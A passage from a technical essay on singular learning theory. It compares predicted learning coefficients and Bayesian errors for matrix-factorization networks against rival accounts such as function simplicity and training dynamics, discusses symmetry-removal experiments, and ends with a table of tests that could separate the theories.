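| One matrix | 50 | 50 | 0.0050 |
| One matrix with cubed entries | 16.7 | 50 | 0.0017 |
| Two matrices, 10 hidden neurons | 37.5 | 50 | 0.0038 |
| Two matrices, 20 hidden neurons | 50 | 50 | 0.0050 |
| Three matrices, width 10 | 33.5 | 50 | 0.0034 |
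| Ten or more matrices, width 10 | 27.5 | 50 | 0.0028 |

If only the function's simplicity mattered, the last column would be constant. SLT predicts how its values differ. Writing each matrix entry as 1 + w³ would separate the two views more clearly, because the matrix of ones then has λ = 16.7 and the zero matrix has λ = 50. If the zero matrix were still three times easier for a Bayesian learner to learn, that would contradict SLT.

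The experimenter has to keep the prior over w flat while changing the parameterization. A prior over w that makes the cubed entries evenly distributed is zero at w = 0. With that prior, λ returns to 1/2 per entry and the learner predicts exactly as it did before the change. So this test separates λ from the simplicity of the function, but not from the parameter-function map, which also depends on the prior over w.

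Training the cubed matrix with gradient descent shows how learning from few examples differs from learning in few steps. When the target is zero, the Bayesian learner needs a third as many examples with cubed entries as with ordinary ones. But suppose gradient descent starts with every entry at 1. An ordinary entry falls to 0.01 at time 4.6, while a cubed entry takes until time 39 because its gradient shrinks faster as w approaches zero. If training stopped at time 10, the cubed network would have the higher test loss, despite its smaller λ.

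In trained networks, varying width is a more useful test than varying depth, because SLT and theories of training dynamics both predict that extra layers strengthen the preference for low rank. When the hidden layer grows from 10 to 20 neurons, λ becomes 50 for every target, so low-rank targets no longer have the advantage of a smaller λ. Gradient descent from small weights should still favor low rank, as in the wide factorizations that Alexander and colleagues studied.

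Larsson cites work by HaoChen and colleagues showing that SGD converges to singular solutions in models whose outputs depend on the squares of the parameters. This agrees with SLT, since a squared entry with a target of zero contributes 1/4 to λ. But HaoChen and colleagues didn't use SLT, and SGD's noise could produce the same preference for singular solutions.

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024), Lim, Putterman and colleagues rebuilt standard networks to remove their symmetries. One method fixes some weights at random constants, in a different pattern for each neuron. The other replaces the activation function with one that mixes the neurons through a fixed random matrix. Bayesian versions of the rebuilt networks trained faster and performed better than standard ones.

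That result is hard to read as evidence about λ. Reordering ten hidden neurons gives up to 3.6 million copies of a solution, but every copy has the same λ, so removing the copies changes the free energy by at most a constant of about 15. Removing a scaling symmetry that exists everywhere doesn't change λ either. SLT's leading term therefore predicts little benefit from removing these symmetries, and the improvement may have come only from the posterior becoming easier to explore. Fixing a neuron's outgoing weights can also prevent the network from switching that neuron off, which would remove some of the degeneracy that does affect λ. Lim and colleagues proved that the first kind of network can still approximate any function if few enough weights are fixed, but they had no such proof for the second. A cleaner experiment would measure λ before and after removing the symmetries, in networks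 that provably compute the same functions.

### The tests side by side

The parameter-function map and SLT share a column because they make the same predictions for Bayesian learners. For trained networks, the predictions in that column rest on the assumption that SGD approximates sampling from the Bayesian posterior.

| Test | SLT and the parameter-function map | Count of curved directions | Simplicity of the function alone | Theories of training | What it can separate |
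|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian error, two 10 × 10 matrices, zero target | 0.00375 | 0 at zero weights | No exact figure | Not addressed | SLT from the curvature count |
| Same network, trained until the loss stops falling | 0.005, by least squares | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | **Useless: all agree** |
| Rank-one target, small initial weights, early stopping | 0.004 | No figure for early stopping | No exact figure | About 0.001 | SLT from training dynamics |
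| Linear network from small weights, stages in training | λ rises as the loss falls | Count rises too | Simple functions come first | Strong components come first | **Useless: all agree** |
| Equal-loss pair, more data | Odds grow as n^(1/4) | Odds grow as n^(1/2) | No growth | Almost no growth with tiny steps | SLT from all three |
| Equal-loss pair, wider initial weights | Almost no change | No change | No change | Share of w = 1 falls from 75% to 57% | Training dynamics from the rest |
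| Cubed entries, zero target | Bayesian error falls by two-thirds | 0 at zero weights | No change | Slower approach to zero from a distance | SLT from function simplicity |
| Hidden layer widened from 10 to 20 | λ no longer favors low rank | Still favors low rank at small weights | Still favors low rank | Still favors low rank from small weights | SLT's leading term from the rest |
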